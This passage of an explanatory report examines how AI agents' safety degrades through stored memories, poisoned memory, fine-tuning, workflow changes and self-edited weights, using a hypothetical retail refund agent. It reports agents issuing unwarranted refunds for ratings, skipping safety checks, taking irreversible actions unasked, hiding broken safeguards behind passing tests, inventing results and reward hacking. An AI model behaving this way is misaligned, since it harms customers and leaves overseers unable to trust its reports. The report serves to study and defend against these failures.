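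The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the content of the notes. The prompt that introduced them also encouraged the model to use strategies from earlier successful tasks, which may itself have contributed to the drop. When Shao and colleagues instead told the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%, while the agent fixed as many bugs as before. However, the new wording restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

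### Repeating whatever earned a reward

In another experiment, closer to the retailer's situation, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw three past successes and three past failures, then received a new request for which the previously successful action was wrong. In one service case, a customer asked only about the exchange policy, and the agent issued a refund because refunds had earned the highest ratings. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

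The table gives the number of unsafe responses in one of three runs.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

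Without memory, none of the models gave an unsafe response. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses, including its own, but human judges disagreed with it on at most two cases per model. Shao and colleagues say in summary that leading models, including GPT-5, behaved unsafely in more than 60% of cases. That is roughly right for the average, but GPT-5's rate in this run was 35%.

The models did much better in finance than in customer service. Shao and colleagues suggest that obvious danger triggers a model's safety training more strongly. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, told the user with the gunshot wound to call emergency services, and explained that it was overriding the low ratings such advice had received. Refund decisions rarely involve obvious danger, and in the service cases every model gave an unsafe response at least 80% of the time. Here too, the reference-only instruction cut the average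 unsafe rate, from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Because Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand, these cases show how models use a skewed record but not how often an agent would build one. They also ran a simulation in which the memory started empty and Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the service agent for 100 rounds. The agent's answers to ten test questions stayed about equally safe until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before that, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

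This was a single simulated history, and the incentives may have been unrealistic. The rating prompt printed in the paper gives high scores only to a representative who lies about a product, which is a poor fit for a test about refunds. Still, the retailer could easily create a similar incentive by rewarding its agent for customer satisfaction, since most customers like refunds. Its daily cap would limit the cost but wouldn't remove the incentive.

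### Training, tools and workflow in the same study

Shao and colleagues found problems in the other three parts of an agent as well.

| Part that changed | Test | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals of malicious coding requests (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests (a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
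| Workflow | Refusals of malicious coding requests (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools | Refusals to adopt projects containing hidden malicious code (Qwen3-235B) | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |

To study changes to the model itself, Shao and colleagues examined Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. On a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in the four models they tested. Two of these were coding models, and their refusal rates for malicious coding requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. The training problems contained nothing harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden change in the refund simulation. Further training on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour reversed most of the loss in the one model where they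 tried it.

An automatic optimiser changed the workflow to choose among three answers instead of producing just one, which raised the score on short programming problems from 81.6% to 93.3%. The selection step tended to prefer the more detailed answer, which could be more harmful when the request was malicious. The fix was a sentence telling that step to avoid unsafe answers.

The tool results show poor security, but they can't show a decline because there was no earlier version to compare. Across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it on a riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The agents also rarely noticed malicious code in outside projects unless the prompt told them to check for it.

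Shao and colleagues tested memory and training on different models, so their results don't show which does more damage. They compared memory with workflow changes on Qwen2.5-72B and concluded that workflow changes were worse, but neither was clearly safer. Successful attacks rose more with the new workflow, by 29 points against 22, while refusals fell slightly more with memory, by 34 points (from 46.3% to 11.9%) against 31.

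### Lessons applied where they don't belong

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might use their memories more carefully. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes the memory and tool tests in a wider assessment of AI risks. It attributes the memory problem to agents storing highly rated cases and retrieving them because a new request looks similar. Similarity is a poor guide to whether the old action was right or would be right again.

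*The Memory Trap* (2026) avoids the problem of hand-written memories by using memory from agents' own work. Frontier agents did harmless work, then began new sessions with or without the resulting memory. This memory was either the agents' own notes or the raw transcripts, and nobody had tampered with it. The notes led agents to take irreversible actions in simulated high-stakes tasks without asking the user, and to skip safety checks. Agents with memory also endorsed incorrect work, rejected sound work and hid broken safeguards behind passing tests.

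At the retailer, a clerk might tell the agent to stop asking for confirmation each time it corrects a label. If the agent writes down "Staff don't want confirmation questions", it may retrieve that note when it is about to send order records outside the company. The clerk's instruction was only about labels, which staff can correct in seconds, but the note leaves out that limit.

Even records of sensible plans can have side effects. Shao and colleagues gave two models about 1,300 plans from Memento, the case-based system that answered research questions, and tested them on 30 tasks that required deliberately broken tools. Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result on 73.3% of the tasks with the plans and 63.3% without them, while GPT-4.1 did so on 70% and 60%. Each increase is only three tasks, so this is weak evidence, but a memory full of finished plans could plausibly make an agent less likely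 to report that it can't finish a task.

### How an error spreads

Agents tend to produce answers like the ones they retrieve from memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this experience following and identifies error propagation as one result. A mistake in a stored case reappears when the agent retrieves that case for a similar task.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) measured the immediate effect of wrong instructions in memory. In a controlled experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of reusable instructions with the same purpose, one correct and one containing a wrong rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. It completed about 7 tasks (23%) without instructions, about 12 (40%) with the correct ones and about 6 (20%) with the wrong ones. The wrong instructions removed the benefit of memory, but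 a difference of about one task is little evidence that they made the agent worse than having no memory.

An error can also outlast the note that introduced it. Suppose the refund agent stores "Refund missing parcels quickly" on Monday. On Thursday it follows the note, refunds a customer immediately and gets a grateful reply. A nightly job reads Thursday's log and writes a new lesson, "Prompt refunds keep customers happy". The second lesson looks like independent support for the first, but the agent paid promptly only because of Monday's note.

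Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. To limit it, they designed an agent that keeps the logs and outcomes of past tasks but no lessons. For each new task, the agent either uses the logs directly or draws guidance from them, and it discards that guidance afterwards. They compared this agent with a version that stored the guidance for reuse.

| Model and tasks | Success when guidance is stored | Success when guidance is discarded |
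|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance worked better in all four comparisons, though two of the gaps were small. Copied errors could explain this, but stored guidance may also suit new tasks less well than guidance written for them. A separate audit found that lessons descended from a suspect lesson were more often suspect themselves. Wang and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, since harder tasks could make both the earlier and later lessons look bad. All their results concern task success rather than safety.

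Stored lessons can still be useful. Across nine combinations of models and tasks, agents with stored lessons succeeded 49.0% of the time on average, compared with about 41% for a basic agent without memory and 53.5% for one that stored only logs. Screening lessons before storing them also helped on the shopping tasks, where success rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson. But adding the screened lessons to the agent that normally discards its guidance lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, so lessons that pass a check can still reduce success in another system.

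### Old facts and other people's data

A note that was true when the agent wrote it can become false. Once the carrier fixes its scanners, the note about early scans will keep delaying refunds for customers whose parcels really are missing, and its good record will make it hard to remove. If the note led to 200 correct decisions before the repair and 20 wrong ones after it, its success rate is still 91%.

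Any system that cleans up memory by past results can keep bad records. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* proposes deleting records that the agent rarely retrieves or that have proved unhelpful as examples. That should remove much of the clutter, but the carrier note would survive for months. The lesson that refunds earn high ratings might survive indefinitely, because it works by the agent's own measure. The retailer needs expiry dates and outside checks to catch either one.

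Memory can also carry information from one customer to another. If the agent stores "Mrs Lee's parcels go to her sister's address during the week" in a shared memory, it may retrieve the note for another customer with a similar delivery problem and reveal the address, even without an attack. Jayaram and colleagues point out that a lesson from one user may also be wrong for another. A customer who travels for work may be happy to wait a week for a missing parcel, but the agent shouldn't conclude that all customers are.

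Removing names before storage helps only partly, because an unusual order can still identify a customer. Separate memory stores are safer, but the retailer gives up some shared learning. Jayaram and colleagues base their case for private notes on the design of memory systems, so the size of the risk in practice remains uncertain.

### Deliberate contamination

Someone may also plant misleading material in an agent's memory. A planted memory can affect every later task that retrieves it, whereas an ordinary deceptive message affects one task. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents whose memory already contains misleading items. The agents behaved unsafely in 75.9% of cases in the first round, 75.2% in the second and 80.1% in the third, averaged over the models and two kinds of task. When users also gave biased feedback, the rate rose from 71.6% to 87.8% over the three rounds. These figures don't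 measure how often an outsider would succeed in planting such memories.

Adding safety guidelines to the prompt reduced the first-round rate on question-answering tasks from 76.2% to 55.5%. On multi-step tasks, which are closer to what business agents do, the guidelines failed entirely.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) reports better results from a defence that a language model revises after failures. The version that Claude Opus 4.6 developed let 7.7% of memory attacks succeed. The version that GPT-5.5 developed let 20.3% succeed and was overly restrictive. It scored 7.2% on one measure of the agent's usefulness, compared with 85.3% for the Claude version. At the retailer, a defence that restrictive might stop most fraud but also turn away honest customers.

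A 7.7% success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success may be enough if the planted item stays in memory. So the retailer needs its quotas and its limits on who can retrieve a note, whatever filter it uses.

### Why deleting a note may not undo it

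Once staff find a bad note, the obvious response is to delete it. Wang and colleagues set out what this leaves behind. Let S be the stored lessons, D those among them that descend from the bad note, and M the logs of past tasks. If staff delete a set of lessons R, then afterwards

S⁺ = S \ R, D⁺ = D \ R, M⁺ = M,

where "\" means "without". If R contains only the original note, every descendant remains, and so does every log of a task in which the agent followed it. This follows directly from the definitions and isn't an experimental result. Tallam's experiment, in which much of a changed style survived in the memory after he restored the agent's original self-description, suggests that such leftovers can matter.

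The remaining logs can produce new bad lessons. Wang and colleagues write the chance that this happens in one round of lesson-writing as

q × α × η,

where q is the chance that the agent draws on at least one log influenced by a bad lesson, α is the chance that the new lesson is then bad too, and η is the chance that the memory accepts it. Suppose these are 20%, 30% and 50%. The product is 3%, so if the agent drafts 100 lessons a week, about three bad ones with this ancestry will enter the memory. If a stricter reviewer accepts only 10% of them, the number falls to 0.6 a week. If staff exclude every affected log, q is zero and this route closes.

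If the harness recorded which notes the agent saw in each case, the retailer's staff can find the logs they need to exclude and every lesson drawn from them. Otherwise, the only reliable remedy is to restore the whole memory to a date before the note appeared.

Discarding lessons after use doesn't fully solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that temporary guidance can still influence a log that the agent may consult later.

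### What remains of the case for memory first

The argument for allowing memory before training was that a note affects only some requests, so most of the agent's safety record still applies. In the SE-Agent experiment, the notes went into the prompt for every request, so they affected as many requests as new weights would, and the agent's earlier refusals were a poor guide to its later behaviour. Memory has the advantage over training only if the company limits each note to a small share of requests.

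Memory is also only easier to change than weights if the company can find what needs changing. Without memory, none of the models gave an unsafe response in the 40 cases, which suggests clearing the memory would remove this particular problem. But in the refund simulation, the agent changed within about ten rounds, after one misleading success. If the retailer runs the same set of test requests every week, including some the agent should refuse, it will know roughly when the agent changed and which copy of the memory to restore. Tests of task success alone could miss the change, or even show an improvement.

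The evidence therefore supports a memory stage in which the company limits what the agent can write, how long each note lasts and which requests can retrieve it, even though the agent's weights are fixed. An agent that adds unreviewed lessons to a shared memory every day could well be riskier than one the company retrains once and tests thoroughly before release, although none of these studies compares the two directly.

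## What training the weights changes

Suppose the retailer retrains the refund agent's model on last year's 52,000 refund decisions to improve its judgement about late parcels. The agent uses the same weights to refuse when a stranger asks for a customer's address. Training can change that behaviour too, even if no example in the data mentions an address.

### Why an update reaches beyond its purpose

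Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased. One training step on task A changes the weights θ to

θ′ = θ − η∇L_A(θ),

where L_A is the loss on task A and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Task B uses the same weights, so its loss changes as well, by approximately

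−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B.

If the gradients for two tasks point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and a training step on one task also helps the other. If the dot product is negative, the step makes the other task worse. For example, a model with only two weights might have a gradient of (2, 1) for refunds and (−1, 1) for protecting addresses. The dot product is −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on refunds lowers the refund loss by about 0.5 and raises the address loss by about 0.1.

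If the gradients were at right angles, a small step would leave B almost unchanged. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this protection doesn't last over many steps, because the curvature of the loss can gradually bend the path of training towards weights that matter for safety, even when the first steps avoid them. Under the paper's conditions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

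### How far each kind of training confines the change

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both change every weight in the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of requests and good replies, and each training step makes those replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, each reply receives a reward score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

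An adapter is a small set of additional weights that a company trains while the original weights stay fixed. The common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a matrix of weights W with

W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B and A together contain 262,144, or 1.6% as many. This restricts the kinds of change that training can make, but the adapter still takes part in every request for which the harness loads it. The retailer could load it only for disputed deliveries and use the original model for everything else. The old safety record would then still apply to the other requests, as it does with a narrow note.

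### How harmless data can weaken refusals

The best-known early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). The researchers fine-tuned two models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, gave each model 330 harmful requests, and had GPT-4 score the replies. After one pass through the Alpaca collection, the share of replies given the worst possible score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

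Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on as few as 100 harmless examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer and the final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Before training, the MMLU scores were 68.6% for Llama 3.1 and 74.3% for Qwen2.5.

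| Model and method | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU after 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Adapters prevented almost all of the early damage. With 5,000 examples they still protected Qwen fairly well, but Llama became much less safe.

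The results for full training probably overstate the risk of a careful update. A score of 28% on MMLU is barely better than guessing among four options, and no company would knowingly release a model that damaged. Guo and colleagues also used a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more passes through the data than the defaults in the 2023 experiments. The 2023 paper found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. The Qwen result after 100 examples is more worrying, because a company that tested only knowledge and skill might well have released that model. Its MMLU score fell by less than five points, to 69.7%, while unsafe answers rose from 7% to 64%.

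Screening the data would not have solved the problem. Guo and colleagues took a version of Llama that had given no unsafe answers and trained it on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. It then gave unsafe answers to 54.2% of harmful requests, compared with 83.0% after training on random examples. Researchers disagree about why safety is so fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, that it depends on a small share of the weights, and that models tend to return to what they learned before safety training.

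### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Training can also make a model harmful in ways its data never showed, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

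*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects, so insecure code isn't the only cause. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and a clerk reviewing the retailer's training data would be more likely to miss subtle errors.

The effect also appears in larger and newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained four models on insecure code, and matched versions on secure code for comparison. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Alignment fell in all four models after the insecure training. The two Qwen models, with 235 and 397 billion parameters, used rank-32 adapters, so an adapter doesn't reliably confine this kind of change.

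However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varied between test questions. They also tried different learning schedules, but none clearly avoided the problem while teaching the narrow task equally well.

Harmless data can hide the misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, even with only 20% insecure code in the mix. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions, but not to those with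 a coding cue.

The retailer could create a similar problem by accident. If some clerks wrongly told customers last year that they had no right to a refund, a model trained on those replies might pass a general safety test but still mislead customers, or do something worse, when they ask about refunds. The retailer should therefore also test the model on questions that closely resemble the training data. The experiments don't show how likely this problem is, because their training data was much more consistently harmful than most business records.

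Reinforcement learning can cause a related problem through reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For instance, if the reward counts closed cases, the refund agent might learn to close cases before customers can reply. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that a model remained misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback. The 2025 study also describes inoculation prompting, a countermeasure that Anthropic has used in training its own models. Developers state in the training prompt that the exploit is allowed, so the model is less likely to learn that it is a dishonest assistant.

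In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own replies or on examples that included reasoning. These tests used supervised fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

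### Forgetting under the two methods

Loss of refusals is one example of catastrophic forgetting. Several studies have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained dozens of models with varied settings and compared how much each learned and forgot. At similar gains on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. The gap was widest for mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with sharp losses in other abilities.

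The paper found that forgetting could be predicted from how far the new model's choices had moved from the old model's. It measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an old probability p and a new probability q of each action a, one form of it is

KL = Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)].

Suppose the old refund agent paid half of late-parcel claims immediately and asked the customer to wait on the other half. If the new agent pays 60% immediately, the divergence is about 0.02. If it pays 90% immediately, the divergence is about 0.51, 25 times as large. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less divergence because the model learns from replies it already produces, whereas supervised examples may be replies it would almost never have written.

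In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also trace the advantage to the use of the model's own replies. They compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models, using instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic tasks. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did at least as well on the new task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) is less favourable to reinforcement learning, which preserved more of the internal structure of the one 3-billion-parameter model tested but learned the new task more slowly. The paper also notes that the divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting.

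A company can reduce forgetting under either method by mixing some of the model's earlier training data into the new data, a technique called replay. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting and allows a high learning rate, which makes training cheaper. The retailer can't obtain the original data for most commercial models, but it may be able to generate a substitute. The developers of Jupiter-N, which is based on the openly available Nemotron 3 Super, combined original data with new replies from the unmodified model (*Jupiter-N Technical Report*, 2026). The retailer could likewise generate replies from its unmodified model to ordinary customer questions and to requests that the agent should refuse.

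A model that keeps its old skills after training may still be unsafe. Reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning, and in Shao and colleagues' tests, models trained on problems they generated themselves refused fewer harmful requests.

### Inspecting a weight change

Staff can read a note, but they have to judge new weights mainly by what the agent does in tests.

Language models can read some information from weights, but not much. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model worked out which game a small network had learned to play. It couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too ready to agree with users), but it could after inspecting their attention patterns, which show how a model draws on different parts of its input. In the paper's own tests, the model had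 to read weights without running code, and it seemed to rely on simple arithmetic and prior expectations instead of tracing how the network worked.

Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations, can now show roughly where some failures occur. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activity from a safe model into the version that had stopped refusing. This closed 96.9% of the gap between the two models in how strongly they preferred refusing to complying. The damaged model evidently still detected harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turned that detection into a refusal. Developers could therefore monitor those layers during training.

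These tools can also help a company choose its tests. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on test questions, measured before narrow training, partly predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. A company could use those predictions to test the riskiest questions more heavily, though it would still need to check the trained model's answers to know whether the model was safe. It would also need access to the model's internals. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed don't have that access because they use closed models.

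### Objections to putting weights last

The weights themselves are easier to restore than memory, provided the company has a copy or its supplier still offers the old version. Reloading a checkpoint, an exact copy of the weights saved before training, brings back the same model. Removing a bad note from memory may mean tracing every later note and log that it influenced.

Reloading the checkpoint doesn't undo the payments and disclosures the agent made in the meantime, or remove the notes it wrote. If the agent saves a note on one case in ten and staff take three days to find the fault, the memory contains about 43 notes written under the faulty weights, and the restored model may follow them. Restoring memory doesn't reverse past actions either, so this limit isn't specific to weights, but it makes the exactness of a checkpoint less of an advantage than it first appears.

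Training in batches gives the company one fixed version to test, while an agent that writes notes every day keeps changing. This difference is a strong argument against unrestricted memory, but it comes from the update schedule, which a company can choose for both weights and memory. The table assumes that the retailer tests each new version from scratch and wants 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.2%, which takes about 1,150 requests without a failure.

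| Schedule | Versions a year | Clean test requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| New weights every quarter | 4 | 4,600 |
| New notes released together every quarter | 4 | 4,600 |
| New notes every day | 365 | About 420,000 |
| New weights every five hours | 1,752 | About 2 million |

The last row matches the five-hour cycle that Cursor reports for its coding agent, although Cursor may not test to this standard. Even when weights are updated as often as memory, memory keeps its other advantages, because staff can read the notes and limit where the harness retrieves them. A company that can't limit retrieval has good reason to reverse the usual order and retrain every quarter instead.

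Training can also make a model safer, so putting it last might delay a useful repair. After training on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring unsafe answers back to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes direct edits that strengthen the parts of a model that detect harmful requests and produce refusals. The edited models were substantially safer than the originals, even against new attacks designed specifically for them.

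Other methods try to prevent the damage during training. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses an outside judge and signals from inside the model to detect unsafe behaviour as training proceeds. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a method that corrects an adapter's update when it moves too far from the directions associated with safety.

The case for training the weights last applies to routine learning from the agent's work. An urgent safety repair is a reasonable exception, and a company that knows its model is unsafe shouldn't wait until the memory stage is over to fix it. But a repair changes the weights for every request, so it needs the same tests as any other training. Dubiński and colleagues found that a repair can look complete on standard questions and still fail on questions that resemble the original bad data.

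### An agent that edits its own weights between working periods

If an agent could check its own updates well enough, a company might not need to keep weight changes rare. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in November, in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*. Their agent runs on Qwen3.5-27B and uses text commands to do simulated household tasks, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It has at most 50 steps per task. A reply that reaches 512 tokens without giving a command wastes a step, and the original agent wasted nearly half of its steps this way.

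At night, Fan and colleagues' term for the time between working periods, the agent examines a record of 128 practice tasks and looks for the cause of its failures. It can write code that changes its weights, but it can't use gradients. It has 20 rounds in which to run itself, and it uses most of them to compare an edited copy with the current version on the same tasks and random seeds. Once it has chosen an edit, both versions attempt 256 unseen practice tasks. The agent then decides whether to keep the edit. It is instructed to do so only if the edit clearly reduces the failure it was meant to fix and the share of completed tasks hasn't clearly fallen.

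On the second of four nights, the agent found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished short replies from those that ran out of tokens. It changed one of the model's 1,184 tensors (blocks of weights) by

W ← W + 10uuᵀW,

where u is the direction of that pattern. This multiplies the layer's output along u by 11 and leaves the rest unchanged. In the final check, wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points.

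Fan and colleagues then compared the edited and original agents on new tasks, with 48 runs of each task. The edited agent succeeded in 45.2% of runs, up from 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2). It also used about 8% fewer tokens. The improvement is convincing for this environment because the researchers fixed the tasks and the statistical test in advance. In 11.9% of paired runs, the original agent succeeded and the edited one failed, while in 15.5% only the edited agent succeeded. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because a different command early in a task can change everything after it.

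On the other three nights, the agent kept no edits. On the fourth night, an edit appeared to raise the share of completed tasks in practice tests, but the final check on the reserved tasks showed no gain, so the agent withdrew it.

An earlier study, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), let models edit themselves to improve at mathematics and, at first, decide without such a check whether to submit the result. A 9-billion-parameter version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The researchers later added a test on reserved problems for the 27-billion-parameter model. In eight sessions with this test, the model submitted three edits and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 points. Each session started from the original weights, so the study didn't test whether many edits can safely accumulate.

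The household study doesn't settle that question either. Fan and colleagues describe the improvement as stable and continual, but the agent kept only one edit, and its weights were identical after the second, third and fourth nights. The rule for accepting edits could also let small losses build up, because it compares each new version only with the previous one. On the second night, the measured change in completed tasks had a standard error of 2.1 points, so a real loss of two points would usually go unnoticed. Ten such edits could add up to a 20-point loss, and each could pass if it also reduced wasted steps. Comparing every version with the original as well would make the accumulated loss much easier to detect.

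The published tests measure completed tasks, wasted steps and cost, but not whether the agent still refuses harmful requests. The edit also made the agent hesitate less. The share of replies without words such as "Wait" or "However", which signal second thoughts, rose from 42% to 48%. That helps when hesitation only uses up tokens, but at the retailer the agent might write "Wait" when it notices that a refund is going to the wrong John.

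The agent's code for the edit is only a few lines long and far easier to read than the result of ordinary training, but a reader couldn't tell from it what the edit would do. Even the agent first tried two later layers without success, then edited the right layer in the wrong direction before testing the reverse. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding, and this one seems to have involved a lot of search.

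## Testing a policy change before release

Policy changes need testing as much as new model weights do, even when staff can read them. In *From Craft to Constitution* (2025), Xu, Wen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company that edits a prompt to make an agent's tone more professional. The agent starts to misclassify support tickets, and nobody notices.

For policy changes, the gate consists of several tests, from a fixed set of past requests to a small live release.

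### From proposal to adoption

Suppose the retailer has retrained the refund agent to ask more customers with late parcels to wait a day. The proposal should state which requests the change is meant to improve and which it should leave unaffected. In *AskALCF* (2026), a system that supports users of high-performance computers, a change passes only if its target cases improve and its control cases stay stable. The retailer's targets would be late-parcel claims, and its controls would include claims for damaged goods and requests for another customer's address, because training on one kind of request can affect how the agent handles others.

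The retailer then freezes the candidate. It saves an exact copy of the weights, instructions, tools and memory, and tests only that copy.

The retailer should also save the current version. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) tested two ways of undoing an edit to the prompt of a customer service agent for a simulated airline. When they restored a saved prompt, the agent behaved like the original, apart from normal variation between runs. When a model wrote an edit to undo the change without seeing the old prompt, the share of tasks with the same result as under the original prompt was 16 percentage points lower than normal variation would explain.

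Next, the retailer runs regression tests, a fixed set of past requests with known correct answers. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer service agents, combines two results into one score:

S = ½[A + (100 − B)],

where A is the agent's accuracy in simulation and B is the rate of bad cases found on inspection, both in percent. The candidate must score at least as high as the deployed version. However, a gain in accuracy can hide a loss in safety. If accuracy rises from 90% to 94% while bad cases rise from 2% to 5%, the score goes up from 94 to 94.5, and the candidate passes with more than twice as many bad cases.

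*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026), which improves agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, tests each change against separate conditions. On the cases that prompted the change, accuracy or cost must improve, with no fall in accuracy and no material rise in cost. The new version must also do no worse on a separate set of cases. The retailer similarly needs separate limits for wrong payments, wrong refusals and disclosures. It should run each test several times, since *AskALCF* warns that small prompt changes can produce apparent gains that don't replicate.

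The retailer can then use logs of old requests to estimate how the candidate would have handled them. This puts no customers at risk, but it works only if the current agent has sometimes taken the actions the candidate would take.

In a parallel run, the current version and the candidate both receive each live request, but the software carries out only the current version's actions. Staff can then compare what the two versions proposed. They can't see how a customer would have answered the candidate's questions, because the software doesn't send them.

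Finally, the retailer releases the candidate to a small share of traffic, perhaps 5%, or 50 requests a week, with the caps still in place. This can reveal problems that arise only when people respond to the change. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) shows in simulations, including some of road traffic, that an update can look better in a test and still do worse once others adapt to it. For instance, customers might discover that the new agent never asks for evidence on claims under $40. But with only 50 requests a week, the retailer might not notice this until after the full release.

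If the candidate meets the criteria, the retailer adopts it. Otherwise, the retailer restores the saved version, although that can't undo what the candidate has already done. When Wang and Qi deployed three changes that had passed their checks, the changes altered the results of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Twenty results changed from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so the average success rate barely changed. A retailer that watched only the average could fail to notice that its decisions had changed for many customers.

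### Who sets the criteria and who approves

A learning agent should not choose the tests for its own updates. An agent rewarded for closing cases, for instance, might choose the number of closed cases as its criterion.

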